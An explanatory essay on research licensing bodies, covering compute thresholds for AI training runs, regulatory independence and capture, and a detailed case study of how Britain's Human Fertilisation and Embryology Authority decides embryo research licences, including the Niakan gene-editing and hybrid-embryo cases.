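# Licensing bodies for high-risk research, and whether one could oversee AI training runs

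## What a research licence is and how to judge a licensing body

A research licence is legal permission to do a certain kind of research, and starting without one is illegal even if the work goes well. A licensing body, usually a standing committee or agency, grants or refuses each application. It can attach conditions to a licence, and later change or revoke it. Governments tend to set up such bodies where one project could do a great deal of damage, or where many people object to the research on moral grounds. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, for instance, decides which laboratories may experiment on human embryos and for what purpose. Since 2023 some AI companies, researchers and legislators have proposed something similar for training runs, the computations that produce AI models.

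### Prior approval and the alternatives

Licensing is a form of prior approval, in which an activity is illegal until an official permits it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. Disclosure requires a company to publish information. Registration requires it to give information to the government. For example, someone who agrees to act as a foreign government's agent in the United States must file papers with the Justice Department, which does not decide whether the work is a good idea. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's practice against a standard and reports the result. The consequences of a bad result depend on a separate rule.

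A scheme is best judged a licence if an official can refuse permission before the activity starts, whatever the law calls it. The American Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, so the registration is effectively a licence. By the same test, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are reporting laws. They centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further, but it doesn't require a provider to get permission before it starts training. Under the Act, as guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand information, test a model, order its recall from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide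 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The other main alternative is liability: let the research go ahead and make whoever causes harm pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay in full for the harm
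- whether the party would actually face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Liability works badly for high-risk research in that a laboratory may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or may never be identified as the source. A laboratory whose pathogen escaped and killed a million people could not compensate the families, who might never learn where the outbreak began. But researchers nearly always know their own project better than any official does, which favours liability. Liability can also cost less to enforce, because a court hears a case only once someone has suffered harm, whereas regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm has occurred (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*).

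Shavell argued in 1984 that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraint. That seems right for research that could cause a catastrophe, but a licensing body still faces the knowledge problem.

A supervisor can also constrain an activity directly without licensing it, by setting safety rules and punishing breaches. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, describes licensing as the more preventive option. It would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

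### What a licence can cover

A licence can apply to a person, a site, a product or a project. A medical licence certifies that a doctor is competent and leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. A site licence covers a building and how it is run. A product licence, such as one for a vaccine, is based on trials of the finished product. A project licence permits one defined piece of research, so the licensing body has to judge the purpose and method before the work is done. This is probably the hardest of the four to decide well, because the decision often depends on facts the project is meant to discover.

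Many regimes mix these. Anderljung and colleagues give two American examples of control at the research stage. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, pass a security assessment and submit to inspections, so it is mainly a check on people and sites. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before even a test flight, and must then fly under special restrictions.

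*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) applies the same divisions to AI. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model in one of them and a third to release the model to customers. The second is a project licence. The argument for requiring it, rather than licensing only the release, is that a thief can steal a model before release and that developers use new models internally first. Guha and colleagues object that developers constantly update their software, so any software licence would require somebody to decide how large a change needs a new application.

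### Training runs and compute thresholds

A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. These start out random, and the model can do nothing useful. During the training run, thousands of specialised chips pass data through the model in small pieces called tokens (in text, a word or part of a word) and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The chips do this through additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

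For many language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

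The European Commission's guidelines also allow a hardware-based count of training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip had a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and achieved half of it, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

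Prior approval requires a measure that is available before the work starts, and computation is one of the few. Developers choose the size of the model, the data and the computing cluster in advance, so they can roughly predict the total computation, but they can predict the model's abilities much less well. This helps explain why legislators have settled on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as part of its test for a general-purpose model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold for the heavier European duties on "systemic risk" is 10^25, and that California and New York use 10^26. California's count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence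 Act* (2025).

The run in the example would cross all of these lines, the last of them only narrowly. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and with an error that large the true figure could be as low as 0.84 × 10^26 or as high as 1.56 × 10^26. The rules on what to include matter at least as much as this error. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates private synthetic data for training must count the computation used to generate it, including the samples thrown away. But the developer may leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, so the official total for a small model can omit computation that contributed much of its ability.

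A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 (roughly 10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A body that had to license every such run would see its caseload multiply within those three years unless someone raised the threshold.

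But California's threshold may already be too high. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages of training. A licensing requirement set at California's threshold would not have covered those models. The largest known run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Training computation has therefore become a somewhat less reliable guide to a model's ability, and Guha and colleagues had warned in 2024 that smaller models would keep catching up with larger ones. A threshold also determines only who has to apply for a licence, so somebody still has to decide whether to grant it.

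### The parts of independence

Independence is the ability to decide a case without direction from ministers, a president or the applicant. It has several parts, and a body can have some without others.

- Somebody appoints the members, from some pool and for some length of time. Fixed terms that end in different years make it harder for one government to choose everybody.
- Somebody can dismiss them. Under removal protection this takes a stated cause, such as misconduct. Without it, a member about to annoy the minister has a job to think about.
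- The money comes from somewhere. An annual grant gives the government a lever, and fees give one to the applicants, especially if a few large ones pay most of the total.
- Part-time members rely heavily on what the staff have written for them. If a ministry hires, promotes and instructs those staff, it has a good deal of influence over cases that it never formally decides.
- The body may have the last word, or it may only advise a minister who signs. There are positions in between, for example where the body decides each case but a minister writes the policy it must apply.
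- Courts can strike down a decision that is unlawful or that the body reached unfairly. Judges seldom redo the science. Review also tends to help applicants more than the public, since a refused applicant has an obvious reason to sue and an approval often leaves nobody with both the motive and the legal right.

None of this guarantees much by itself. Members with secure jobs may still be unable to question what a ministry gives them if they have no staff of their own. Protecting members from ministers also doesn't protect them from the industry.

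### How capture happens

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, most visibly through lobbying. Companies have more at stake in each rule than any member of the public does, so they attend every consultation and urge politicians to pressure the regulator. It can also happen when people move between the regulator and the industry. An official who hopes to work for an applicant has a reason to treat it favourably, and one who came from the industry may share its view of which risks are serious.

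The third route to capture is reliance on the applicant's information, which is probably the most important route for new technology. A licensing body that cannot run its own tests has to work from what the applicant chose to measure. Anderljung and colleagues trace capture to this gap in knowledge, which widens when the regulator lacks expert staff. Their suggested precautions include independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, rotation of roles inside the agency, and "cooling off" periods before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated. These precautions can conflict, because a long cooling-off period makes a regulator's job less attractive to the experts the agency needs. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is mainly in industry and academia and is scarce in the American federal government.

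A licensing body captured by the companies it regulates can still be strict. Guha and colleagues argue that licensing can favour established companies, which bear the cost of applying more easily than newcomers do. Established companies may therefore welcome strict and expensive requirements.

### Telling good decisions from bad ones

A licensing body can err through wrongful approval, licensing a project whose risks should have stopped it, or through wrongful refusal, blocking or delaying a project that should have gone ahead. Outcomes alone seldom reveal either error. Suppose a body approves 30 projects, each with a 1% chance of disaster that should have ruled it out. The chance that all 30 end without a disaster is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so a clean record is weak evidence of good judgment. Wrongful refusals are even harder to detect, because nobody can identify the patients an abandoned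 project would have cured.

Quality also depends on speed, consistency and written reasons. Delay harms research even when the body approves it, because teams break up and money runs out. Consistency means that similar applications get similar decisions whichever members are sitting, and an outsider can test it by giving one application to two panels that do not confer. Written reasons let an applicant fix a proposal and a court check the decision. They also show whether the members noticed the main risk.

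A licensing body's approval rate is close to useless for judging whether the body is a rubber stamp or reasonable, though people often cite it as proof of one or the other. Suppose that 5 of 100 applications are unsafe, and that two reviewers each approve 96 and refuse 4. The first reviewer is skilled, and all 4 refusals are unsafe projects. The second refuses applications at random, so each unsafe project has a 4% chance of refusal, and on average the reviewer stops only 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 of them.

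| | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe projects approved | 1 | 4.8 |
| Safe projects refused | 0 | 3.8 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |

The random reviewer catches no unsafe projects about four times in five. The rate also depends on what applicants do before they apply. If clear rules had led the five unsafe teams to redesign their projects first, a perfect reviewer would have approved every project.

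How strict a body should be depends on how much more harm a wrongful approval does than a wrongful refusal. Let a wrongful refusal do 1 unit of harm and a wrongful approval K units. If a project has probability p of being unsafe, approving it has an expected harm of p × K and refusing it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the body should refuse whenever p is greater than 1/(K + 1). If K is 99, it should refuse any project with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. The random reviewer cannot tell the applications apart and has to treat each as 5% likely to be unsafe. That reviewer should refuse all 100 if K is above 19 and approve all 100 if K is below 19, because refusing only four is never better than both of these policies.

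## How Britain's embryo authority decides a research application

Parliament settled the most contentious questions in 1990, so Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has little say over how strict to be on them. The law bans some experiments outright, and the HFEA judges the rest one project at a time.

### From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act

In 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors join egg and sperm in a laboratory. IVF often leaves spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. The government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow, and the committee reported in 1984. The Department of Health's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) traces both the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 and the HFEA to that inquiry. Kenneth Clarke, the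 health secretary who introduced the bill that became the 1990 Act, thought it the most important bill the government had considered in two decades, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

Under section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence can allow a researcher to put a human embryo in an animal, or to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The primitive streak is the line of cells that sets the body's head-to-tail axis, and the law treats it as appearing by day 14 at the latest. The Warnock committee proposed this 14-day limit.

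Applying the 14-day limit takes no judgment. *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, a commentary from the British charity Progress Educational Trust, called it legally "about as fascinating as a brick wall". For 25 years the limit barely restricted researchers, because embryos in a dish died within five or six days. In 2016 the biologist Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz and others kept them alive for longer, and the limit began to stop experiments.

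The HFEA can't extend the 14-day limit on embryo research for any project, however deserving. Its members took a decision on extending the limit in November 2024, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 22 January 2025* (2025), but they can only advise the government. Reform of the law made no progress in the year to March 2026, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

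The penalties are criminal. Anyone who does what no licence could authorise, such as growing an embryo past the limit, faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum is two years for research that the HFEA could have licensed but didn't. An applicant who knowingly or recklessly gives the HFEA false information on an important point to get a licence also faces up to two years. That helps with the knowledge problem, though not when applicants are honestly mistaken.

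### The tests for a research licence

A project has to pass two main tests, both in Schedule 2 of the Act. The HFEA must consider the work "necessary or desirable" for at least one permitted purpose. It must also be satisfied that any use of embryos is necessary for the research.

The 1990 version of the Act had five permitted purposes:

- advances in treating infertility
- knowledge about the causes of congenital disease
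- knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
- better contraception
- ways to detect genetic abnormalities in an embryo before it implants

Regulations in 2001 allowed research on stem cell therapies and serious disease, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* combined the old and new purposes in one list. The current list adds three purposes to the original: knowledge about serious disease, treatments for it, and knowledge about how embryos develop. The 2008 amendments also allowed the HFEA to license research on "human admixed embryos", which combine human and animal material, under the same 14-day limit.

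The purpose test probably excludes very little, because almost any competent experiment on an embryo adds to knowledge about how embryos develop, and "desirable" is an easy standard to meet. Necessity is harder to show, because the applicant has to explain why mice, or human cells already growing in a dish, could not be used instead. Neither test requires the HFEA to weigh a project's value against the moral status of an embryo or to estimate the probability of a disaster. Parliament did the moral weighing when it wrote the Act. It could leave out the probability of a disaster because researchers are not allowed to implant the embryo and must destroy it within two weeks, so it can do little harm outside the laboratory.

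A research licence covers one project, on named premises, under one named supervisor. It lasts up to three years, compared with five for a fertility clinic's treatment licence.

Parliament specified the purposes research may serve but mostly not the techniques it may use, which has helped the law last. Scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR/Cas9 in 2012, four years after the Act's last major revision, and the HFEA could license its use on embryos without new legislation. The rules for treatment are much more specific. Regulations allow two named techniques for preventing a mother from passing on mitochondrial disease, which comes from faults in the small amount of DNA outside the cell nucleus. In a 2022 discussion paper, *The regulation of scientific developments*, the HFEA complained that a third technique would be illegal even if it worked better.

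### Who sits on the authority

The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA under Schedule 1 of the Act. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or commissioned or funded research involving such work. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from those groups. The HFEA has 14 members, so the rule requires four or five of the other 12 to come from them. At the January 2025 meeting, there were five.

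These rules prevent doctors and embryologists from outvoting everybody else, but they allow people with ties to the industry to be members. Three of the 14 members at that January meeting declared links to fertility clinics or the wider fertility sector, and one of the three held a clinic's licence. A member with an interest in a particular licence has to disclose it and normally has to stay out of the decision. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no legal effect.

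Members have limited protection from ministers. Apart from cases such as bankruptcy or a recent prison sentence, the health secretary can remove a member only for six months' absence or for being "unable or unfit" to do the job. But the health secretary also judges who is unfit, and can suspend a member for up to six months at a time while deciding. Members can be reappointed, but terms last at most three years, so a minister who dislikes a member's decisions can wait for the term to end.

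The HFEA hires its own staff, although ministers and the Treasury must approve their terms of employment. Its money comes mainly from the people it regulates. In 2025–26 about 85% came from licence and treatment fees and bank interest, and about 15% from a government grant. Research applicants contribute very little. An application costs £500 to £750, so even 50 at the higher price would bring in £37,500, about half a per cent of the HFEA's £6.8 million operating income. Embryo researchers therefore have no financial leverage over the HFEA, although IVF clinics together might.

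### From first enquiry to appeal

The HFEA describes the process for a new project in *Applying for a research licence*. In order, the steps are:

1. The researchers send in an enquiry form, and HFEA staff advise them on how to meet the committee's requirements.
2. An independent research ethics committee reviews the project.
3. The centre names a "person responsible", who answers in law for the practices used, the suitability of the staff and compliance with the licence. This person first has to complete a self-assessment on the legislation.
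4. The centre submits the application and pays the fee.
5. Outside experts review the application. They check whether it falls within the Act, whether it really requires human embryos, and whether it requires the number and type requested.
6. If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through the protocols.
7. The Licence Committee, a small group drawn from the HFEA, reads the application, the reviews and the inspection report, and decides.

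The committee considers applications every other month, and the HFEA aims to finish most of them within four months of receiving all the information.

No statute requires ethics approval to be in place before the HFEA grants a licence, but the HFEA expects it in its guidance to the committee. The health minister George Freeman explained this in a parliamentary answer that appears in UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016). The distinction between law and guidance mattered in the Niakan case below.

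Every research licence comes with standard conditions. The HFEA (2022) requires, for instance, that donors receive information about the research before they consent. Researchers must label each embryo and use it only for the licensed project, and the centre must keep clinical and research roles separate, so that nobody treating a patient has a research interest in her embryos. The committee can add its own conditions. Each year the person responsible must report how many embryos the project created, used or disposed of, according to the HFEA's newsletter to licence holders. The HFEA publishes the committee's minutes along with the inspection report.

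Members of the HFEA leave some licensing decisions to staff. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the Licence Committee decides every first application for a research licence, as well as revocations, suspensions and the most serious incidents. A panel of three staff members can renew an existing research licence if the case isn't complex or controversial and the committee hasn't reserved it. The panel decides by simple majority, and nobody may abstain. This saves the committee time, but it means employees decide based on a report by their own colleagues.

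An applicant who is refused a licence can require the HFEA to reconsider, a right that took its present form in the 2008 Act. The Licence Committee may first hear the applicant's objections. The second and last stage within the HFEA is a separate panel, described in HFEA's *Appeals Committee*, chaired by a senior barrister and with lay, legal and professional members. Ministers write the rules on who may sit on the panel and Parliament has to approve them, according to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*. Only applicants and licence holders can require reconsideration, so a person who thinks the HFEA should have refused a licence would have to go to court.

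### The Niakan licence

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit the genes of human embryos. It was the first such request in Britain, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. The minutes of the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), published together with the inspection report, give a fairly full account of how the HFEA reached its decision.

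Niakan applied to renew an existing licence with some additions. The project derived stem cells from donated embryos. The HFEA had first licensed it in 2005, and the current licence was due to expire in March 2016. The main addition was CRISPR/Cas9, in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen gene. The enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut often disables the gene. The team hoped to find out which genes an early human embryo needs by disabling one gene at a time and watching how the embryo developed. It would start with OCT4. Mouse embryos without this gene fail to form the cluster of cells that becomes the body, but the gene switches on at different times in mice and humans, so the mouse result might not apply to humans.

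Two outside experts reviewed the application, and both had concerns about the first version. The first doubted that the team could get enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage and was "not able to support the research". The second asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible, why so few survived freezing and thawing, and whether the team had enough experience with the technique. This reviewer also suggested RNA interference, which suppresses a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. Niakan answered both at length and sent the committee two more emails the day before the meeting. The first reviewer amended one section of the review after reading the replies, but it is unclear from the minutes whether this reviewer was persuaded.

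The two inspectors who visited on 20 October 2015 found one major problem. The project's ethics approval did not cover gene editing. The ethics committee had told the Crick to get its HFEA licence first, while the HFEA expected ethics approval first. After several discussions, the ethics committee agreed to go first. It received the application on 11 December and promised to consider it within 35 days, a deadline that fell one day after the HFEA's Licence Committee was due to meet. The inspectors also noticed that an incubator in a shared room had no lock, so another group's staff could in principle have reached the embryos. Niakan agreed not to use the incubator until it had a lock.

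Four members of the Licence Committee, including a bishop, met with a legal adviser on 14 January 2016. On the legal test of necessity, they accepted that some of the genes in question are active in human embryos but not in mouse embryos at the same stage, and that stem cells can't fully replace an embryo. On the test of purpose, they found that the work could add to knowledge of embryo development and might in the long run help with serious disease and infertility. They preferred CRISPR/Cas9 to RNA interference because other studies had found CRISPR/Cas9 efficient and precise.

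The committee members set aside the doubt about the supply of embryos, on the ground that feasibility shouldn't affect their decision. This is debatable, because an experiment likely to fail for lack of material may use up embryos and produce nothing, which the necessity test exists to prevent. Niakan's plan answers the objection better than the committee's legal point does. It set out how many embryos each stage would need, and the team would move to the next stage only if the results of the last one justified it. Niakan's team later edited embryos and published the results in 2017.

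The lawyer told the committee that it could deal with the missing ethics approval by adjourning or by granting the licence with a condition. The committee renewed the licence for the full three years but barred all of the new work until the ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA's staff had acknowledged evidence of that approval. It also asked to see the project's annual returns itself, and kept for itself the decision on all of the project's future applications and renewals, so that staff could not approve them alone.

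The chair signed the minutes on 28 January 2016, and the decision became public on 1 February, when Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported it. The HFEA's 2022 discussion paper wrongly dates the licence to 2015, the year Niakan applied and the inspectors visited. News coverage described the licence as new, but the HFEA correctly announced it as a renewal.

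The HFEA took about four months to decide the application, which seems quick for one of the first licences of its kind in the world. It probably helped that the HFEA had known the project for ten years and that Parliament had already dealt with the public's main worry, the "designer babies" the press wrote about. Placing an edited embryo in a woman was a crime whatever the committee decided.

The inspectors reported that over the three years of the old licence the team had received 736 embryos, thawed 367 and found 118 good enough for research. They also reported that the team used 149 embryos in 2014 alone. Both figures can be right only if "used" includes embryos that were not good enough for research. The committee did not comment on the difference in its minutes, which is surprising because its central test is whether the use of embryos is necessary.

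### Caseload, staff and what the numbers can show

The HFEA's published totals for 2025–26 combine research centres with fertility clinics, which are far more numerous:

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Active clinics and research centres | 139 | 136 |
| Inspections | 88 | 92 |
| New licence applications | 3 | 3 |
| Licence renewals | 24 | 50 |
| Average working days from inspection to decision | 54 | 60 |
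| Staff | 86 | 88 |

These figures give only an upper limit on the research caseload. The HFEA decided on at most three new research projects in each year, and probably fewer, because the three also include any new clinics. Active research licences make up an unknown share of the 136. The source table of the HFEA's work does not list refusals or applications sent back for improvement.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strictly the HFEA screens research, because most of the filtering happens before the committee meets. Staff advise applicants from the first enquiry, and inspectors visit only if the peer reviews are satisfactory. A weak project is therefore more likely to stall or change than to be formally refused. Niakan had answered two rounds of criticism by the time her application reached the committee, but the statistics record only a renewal.

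The committee decides too few cases for anyone to judge from the results how well it spots unfit applications. If three new research applications arrived each year and one in 20 were unfit for a licence, the committee would see an unfit one about once every seven years, which is longer than most members are likely to serve. The minutes are better evidence, and in the Niakan case they show that the members noticed the main objections and answered most of them.

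The authority's 88 employees also inspect clinics, investigate incidents and run a national register of fertility treatment, so only a fraction of their time goes to research. The average of 60 working days, against a target of no more than 80, mostly reflects clinics. The Niakan decision took about 70 working days from the inspection to the public announcement.

The HFEA also has to approve each genetic condition for which clinics may test embryos, and these approvals give some evidence of what happens when cases multiply. Applications rose from 45 in 2024–25 to 84 the next year, and the share it completed on time fell from 95% to 34%. Part of the fall came from a tighter target, which the HFEA had cut from 75 working days to 60 in December 2024, but a small expert body evidently can't double its output in a year.

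The HFEA also favours more embryo research. In its 2022 paper, it wrote that patients would benefit from more licensed embryo research in fertility clinics, and it raised the idea of giving the regulator a legal duty to support innovation. Someone who thinks embryo research is wrong therefore has a fair reason to discount the HFEA's judgment of borderline cases.

### Embryo models and the voluntary code

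The HFEA's authority over embryo research depends on the Act's definition of an embryo. Section 1 defines an embryo as a live human embryo, including an egg that is being fertilised or undergoing any other process that could result in an embryo. Scientists can now grow a structure that resembles an early embryo without an egg or sperm, using human stem cells that arrange themselves under the right conditions. Researchers call this structure a stem cell-based embryo model. The Act does not explicitly cover these models, as HFEA staff told members in January 2025, so a laboratory can make one without applying for a research licence.

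Researchers drew up a voluntary code of practice, first published in July 2024, to fill the gap. It proposes an oversight committee to review projects. Embryo researchers who ignore the HFEA can go to prison, but breaking the code is not a crime and mainly risks a researcher's reputation and perhaps a grant.

At the same January meeting, the HFEA's members agreed that there was a case for some form of statutory regulation of embryo models. They wanted the law to ban the transfer of a model to a human. They also thought that a limit on how long researchers may grow one would eventually be necessary, but they could not say what it should be. The 14-day rule works because every embryo's age can be counted from fertilisation. A model has no equivalent starting point, and it can skip stages or pass through them at a different speed, so its age in days doesn't correspond to a real embryo's development.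 Members suggested defining the limit by the stage a model has reached. That would fit the biology better, but somebody would have to judge each model's stage, and the rule would lose the simplicity that has made the 14-day limit so hard to dispute.

Ministers could act without a new Act of Parliament. Section 1 lets the health secretary extend the definition of "embryo" by regulation when science changes, provided that the thing being added contains no animal DNA. But a model that became an embryo in law would presumably fall under the embryo rules, including the 14-day limit, and a model has no clear day from which to start counting. The HFEA's members want separate rules for the models, which would probably need new legislation. It is also unsettled who would enforce those rules. Discussion has centred on the HFEA, but the government could choose the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates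 the use of human tissue and cells in medicine.

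## How ministers, clinics and campaigners have pressed the embryo authority

The HFEA had run into a gap in the legal definition of an embryo before embryo models were developed. In 2006 two universities asked it for licences to make embryos containing a little animal DNA, and ministers proposed a ban. Parliament had not considered such embryos when it passed the 1990 Act.

### Hybrid embryos, 2006 to 2008

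Teams at King's College London and Newcastle University applied on 7 November 2006 to make "cytoplasmic hybrid" embryos. To make one, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an animal egg with the nucleus of a human cell. The only animal DNA left is the small amount in the egg's mitochondria. The teams hoped to get stem cells this way without using human eggs, which are hard to obtain.

Five weeks later the government published a White Paper, a statement of the laws it planned to introduce. The Scientist's *UK approves hybrid embryos* reported that the public health minister, Caroline Flint, recommended a ban on animal-human hybrids when Parliament next revised the Act. A White Paper doesn't change the law, so the HFEA still had to judge the applications under the existing Act. Its advisory committees had already concluded that these hybrids counted as human embryos. On 10 January 2007 the HFEA's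 members agreed that they could probably license the work but put off both applications until they had consulted the public.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* called the second half of that decision "less courageous" than the first. The HFEA said its lawyers had warned that an unfair process is a classic ground for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully. Its chair also wanted supporters and opponents to have a fair chance to comment. The committee accepted that a public body could hardly ignore such legal advice, but pointed out that a public consultation cannot settle a legal question, and that the HFEA could have held one in early 2006, when scientists first said they might apply. The chief executive, Angela McNab, replied that the HFEA had limited resources and had to choose which future issues to prepare for.

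The HFEA had also made the legal question harder than necessary by treating an embryo with a full human genome as human unless somebody could clearly prove that it could never be viable. The MPs thought this was circular, because the only way to find out whether an embryo is viable is to implant it in a woman, and implanting a hybrid was illegal.

Some researchers were relieved by the delay because they had feared that the HFEA would give in to the government and refuse outright, according to The Scientist's *UK delays hybrid embryo decision*. BioNews' *Embryos hybrid embryos and UK law* reported that the MPs thought the proposed ban was a knee-jerk reaction to a poorly conducted opinion survey. On 17 May 2007 the government published a draft bill and said it was prepared to accept hybrid research in principle, according to a memorandum from the Department of Health.

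The HFEA's consultation, which opened in April, included a questionnaire, a public meeting, discussion groups and an opinion poll. On 5 September the HFEA announced that it saw no fundamental reason to prevent the research. It described public opinion as "very finely divided", with people generally opposed unless the work was tightly regulated and likely to lead to scientific or medical advances. The news site BioEdge accused it of reading the poll too favourably. The 61% in favour had first been told that hybrids would help scientists understand diseases, and only 32% of respondents were unconcerned about what scientists might do next. It's unclear how much either number could legitimately have mattered, since public opinion is not among the Act's tests for a research licence.

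In January 2008 the Licence Committee found that both applications complied with the law and offered each team a one-year licence with detailed conditions, according to Family Law's *Creation of human animal embryos given the go ahead* (2008). The teams had waited 14 months, while the HFEA now aims to decide most research applications within four months.

Ministerial pressure didn't change the result, though it may have contributed to the delay. The MPs found that fear of litigation was behind the deferral, and they found no order from a minister. But waiting also spared the HFEA a confrontation with the government, which had dropped its opposition by September. We can't tell from this episode whether the HFEA would have licensed the work against the wishes of the health ministers who appoint its members.

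Campaigners then challenged the licences in court. In April 2008 Comment on Reproductive Ethics (CORE), a pro-life group, and the Christian Legal Centre asked the High Court to review them. According to The Christian Institute's *Legal challenge lost over hybrid embryos*, they argued that the HFEA should not have licensed hybrids before Parliament had decided whether to allow them. While the case was pending, MPs voted by 336 to 176 to allow hybrid embryos, King's College London (2008) reported, and in November the HFEA extended Newcastle's licence by three years. In December the judge refused permission for a full hearing and called the application "totally without merit". BioNews' *Legal challenge over hybrid embryo research fails* reports that the court declined to comment on the science but found that the HFEA had followed a proper procedure and that its decision was not irrational. The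 court also thought that a ruling against the licences would contradict the will of Parliament, which had by then passed the 2008 Act.

### The plan to abolish the authority

The same White Paper of December 2006 proposed to replace the HFEA with a new Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos. Ministers were therefore planning to abolish the HFEA through a merger while it was considering two applications they disliked. A joint committee of MPs and peers criticised the merger in 2007, and it did not happen.

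The coalition government that took office in May 2010 tried again. It had promised to cut the number of public bodies in health, and in July 2010 it announced that it would transfer the HFEA's functions elsewhere by 2015. Its preferred plan was to move research licensing to the Health Research Authority and everything else to the Care Quality Commission, the general inspector of hospitals and care homes in England. Ministers wanted fewer bodies and less bureaucracy, and neither the announcement nor the later consultation described the transfer as a response to any licence the HFEA had granted or refused.

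The 2012 consultation drew 109 responses, and 75% of them opposed the transfer, according to the Department of Health's *Government response to the consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2013). Not all of the responses concerned the embryo authority, because the plan also covered the Human Tissue Authority, and 40 respondents commented only on that body. Still, the opponents included the British Medical Association, the Wellcome Trust (a large funder of medical research), the BioIndustry Association and the Church of England, which seldom agree about embryos. Their main argument was that the two regulators had built up specialist knowledge that a much larger inspectorate would lose.

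Only 8% supported the transfer, but they included the British Fertility Society, which represents many of the doctors, nurses and scientists who work in fertility clinics. It considered IVF a mainstream medical procedure that no longer needed its own regulator. This counts against the theory that the clinics had captured the HFEA, since people don't usually ask the government to abolish a regulator that serves them well.

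In January 2013 the government dropped the plan and asked Justin McCracken, then chief executive of the Health Protection Agency, to review how the two bodies worked. McCracken's *Review of the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority and the Human Tissue Authority* (2013) recommended keeping them separate. A full merger would have saved only about £0.4 million a year more than combining their finance teams, before counting the cost of the change. In July the Department of Health's *Response to the review of the HFEA and HTA* (2013) accepted all 18 of his recommendations.

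McCracken was much less complimentary about research licensing. Applicants faced "multiple jeopardy" because several organisations had to approve each project, and the process typically took many months. This put some people off applying. It also gave clinics a reason to avoid calling a new technique research, in which case nobody would properly evaluate it or publish the results. Refusal statistics do not capture any of these effects. McCracken proposed that the HFEA join a shared application system run by the Health Research Authority.

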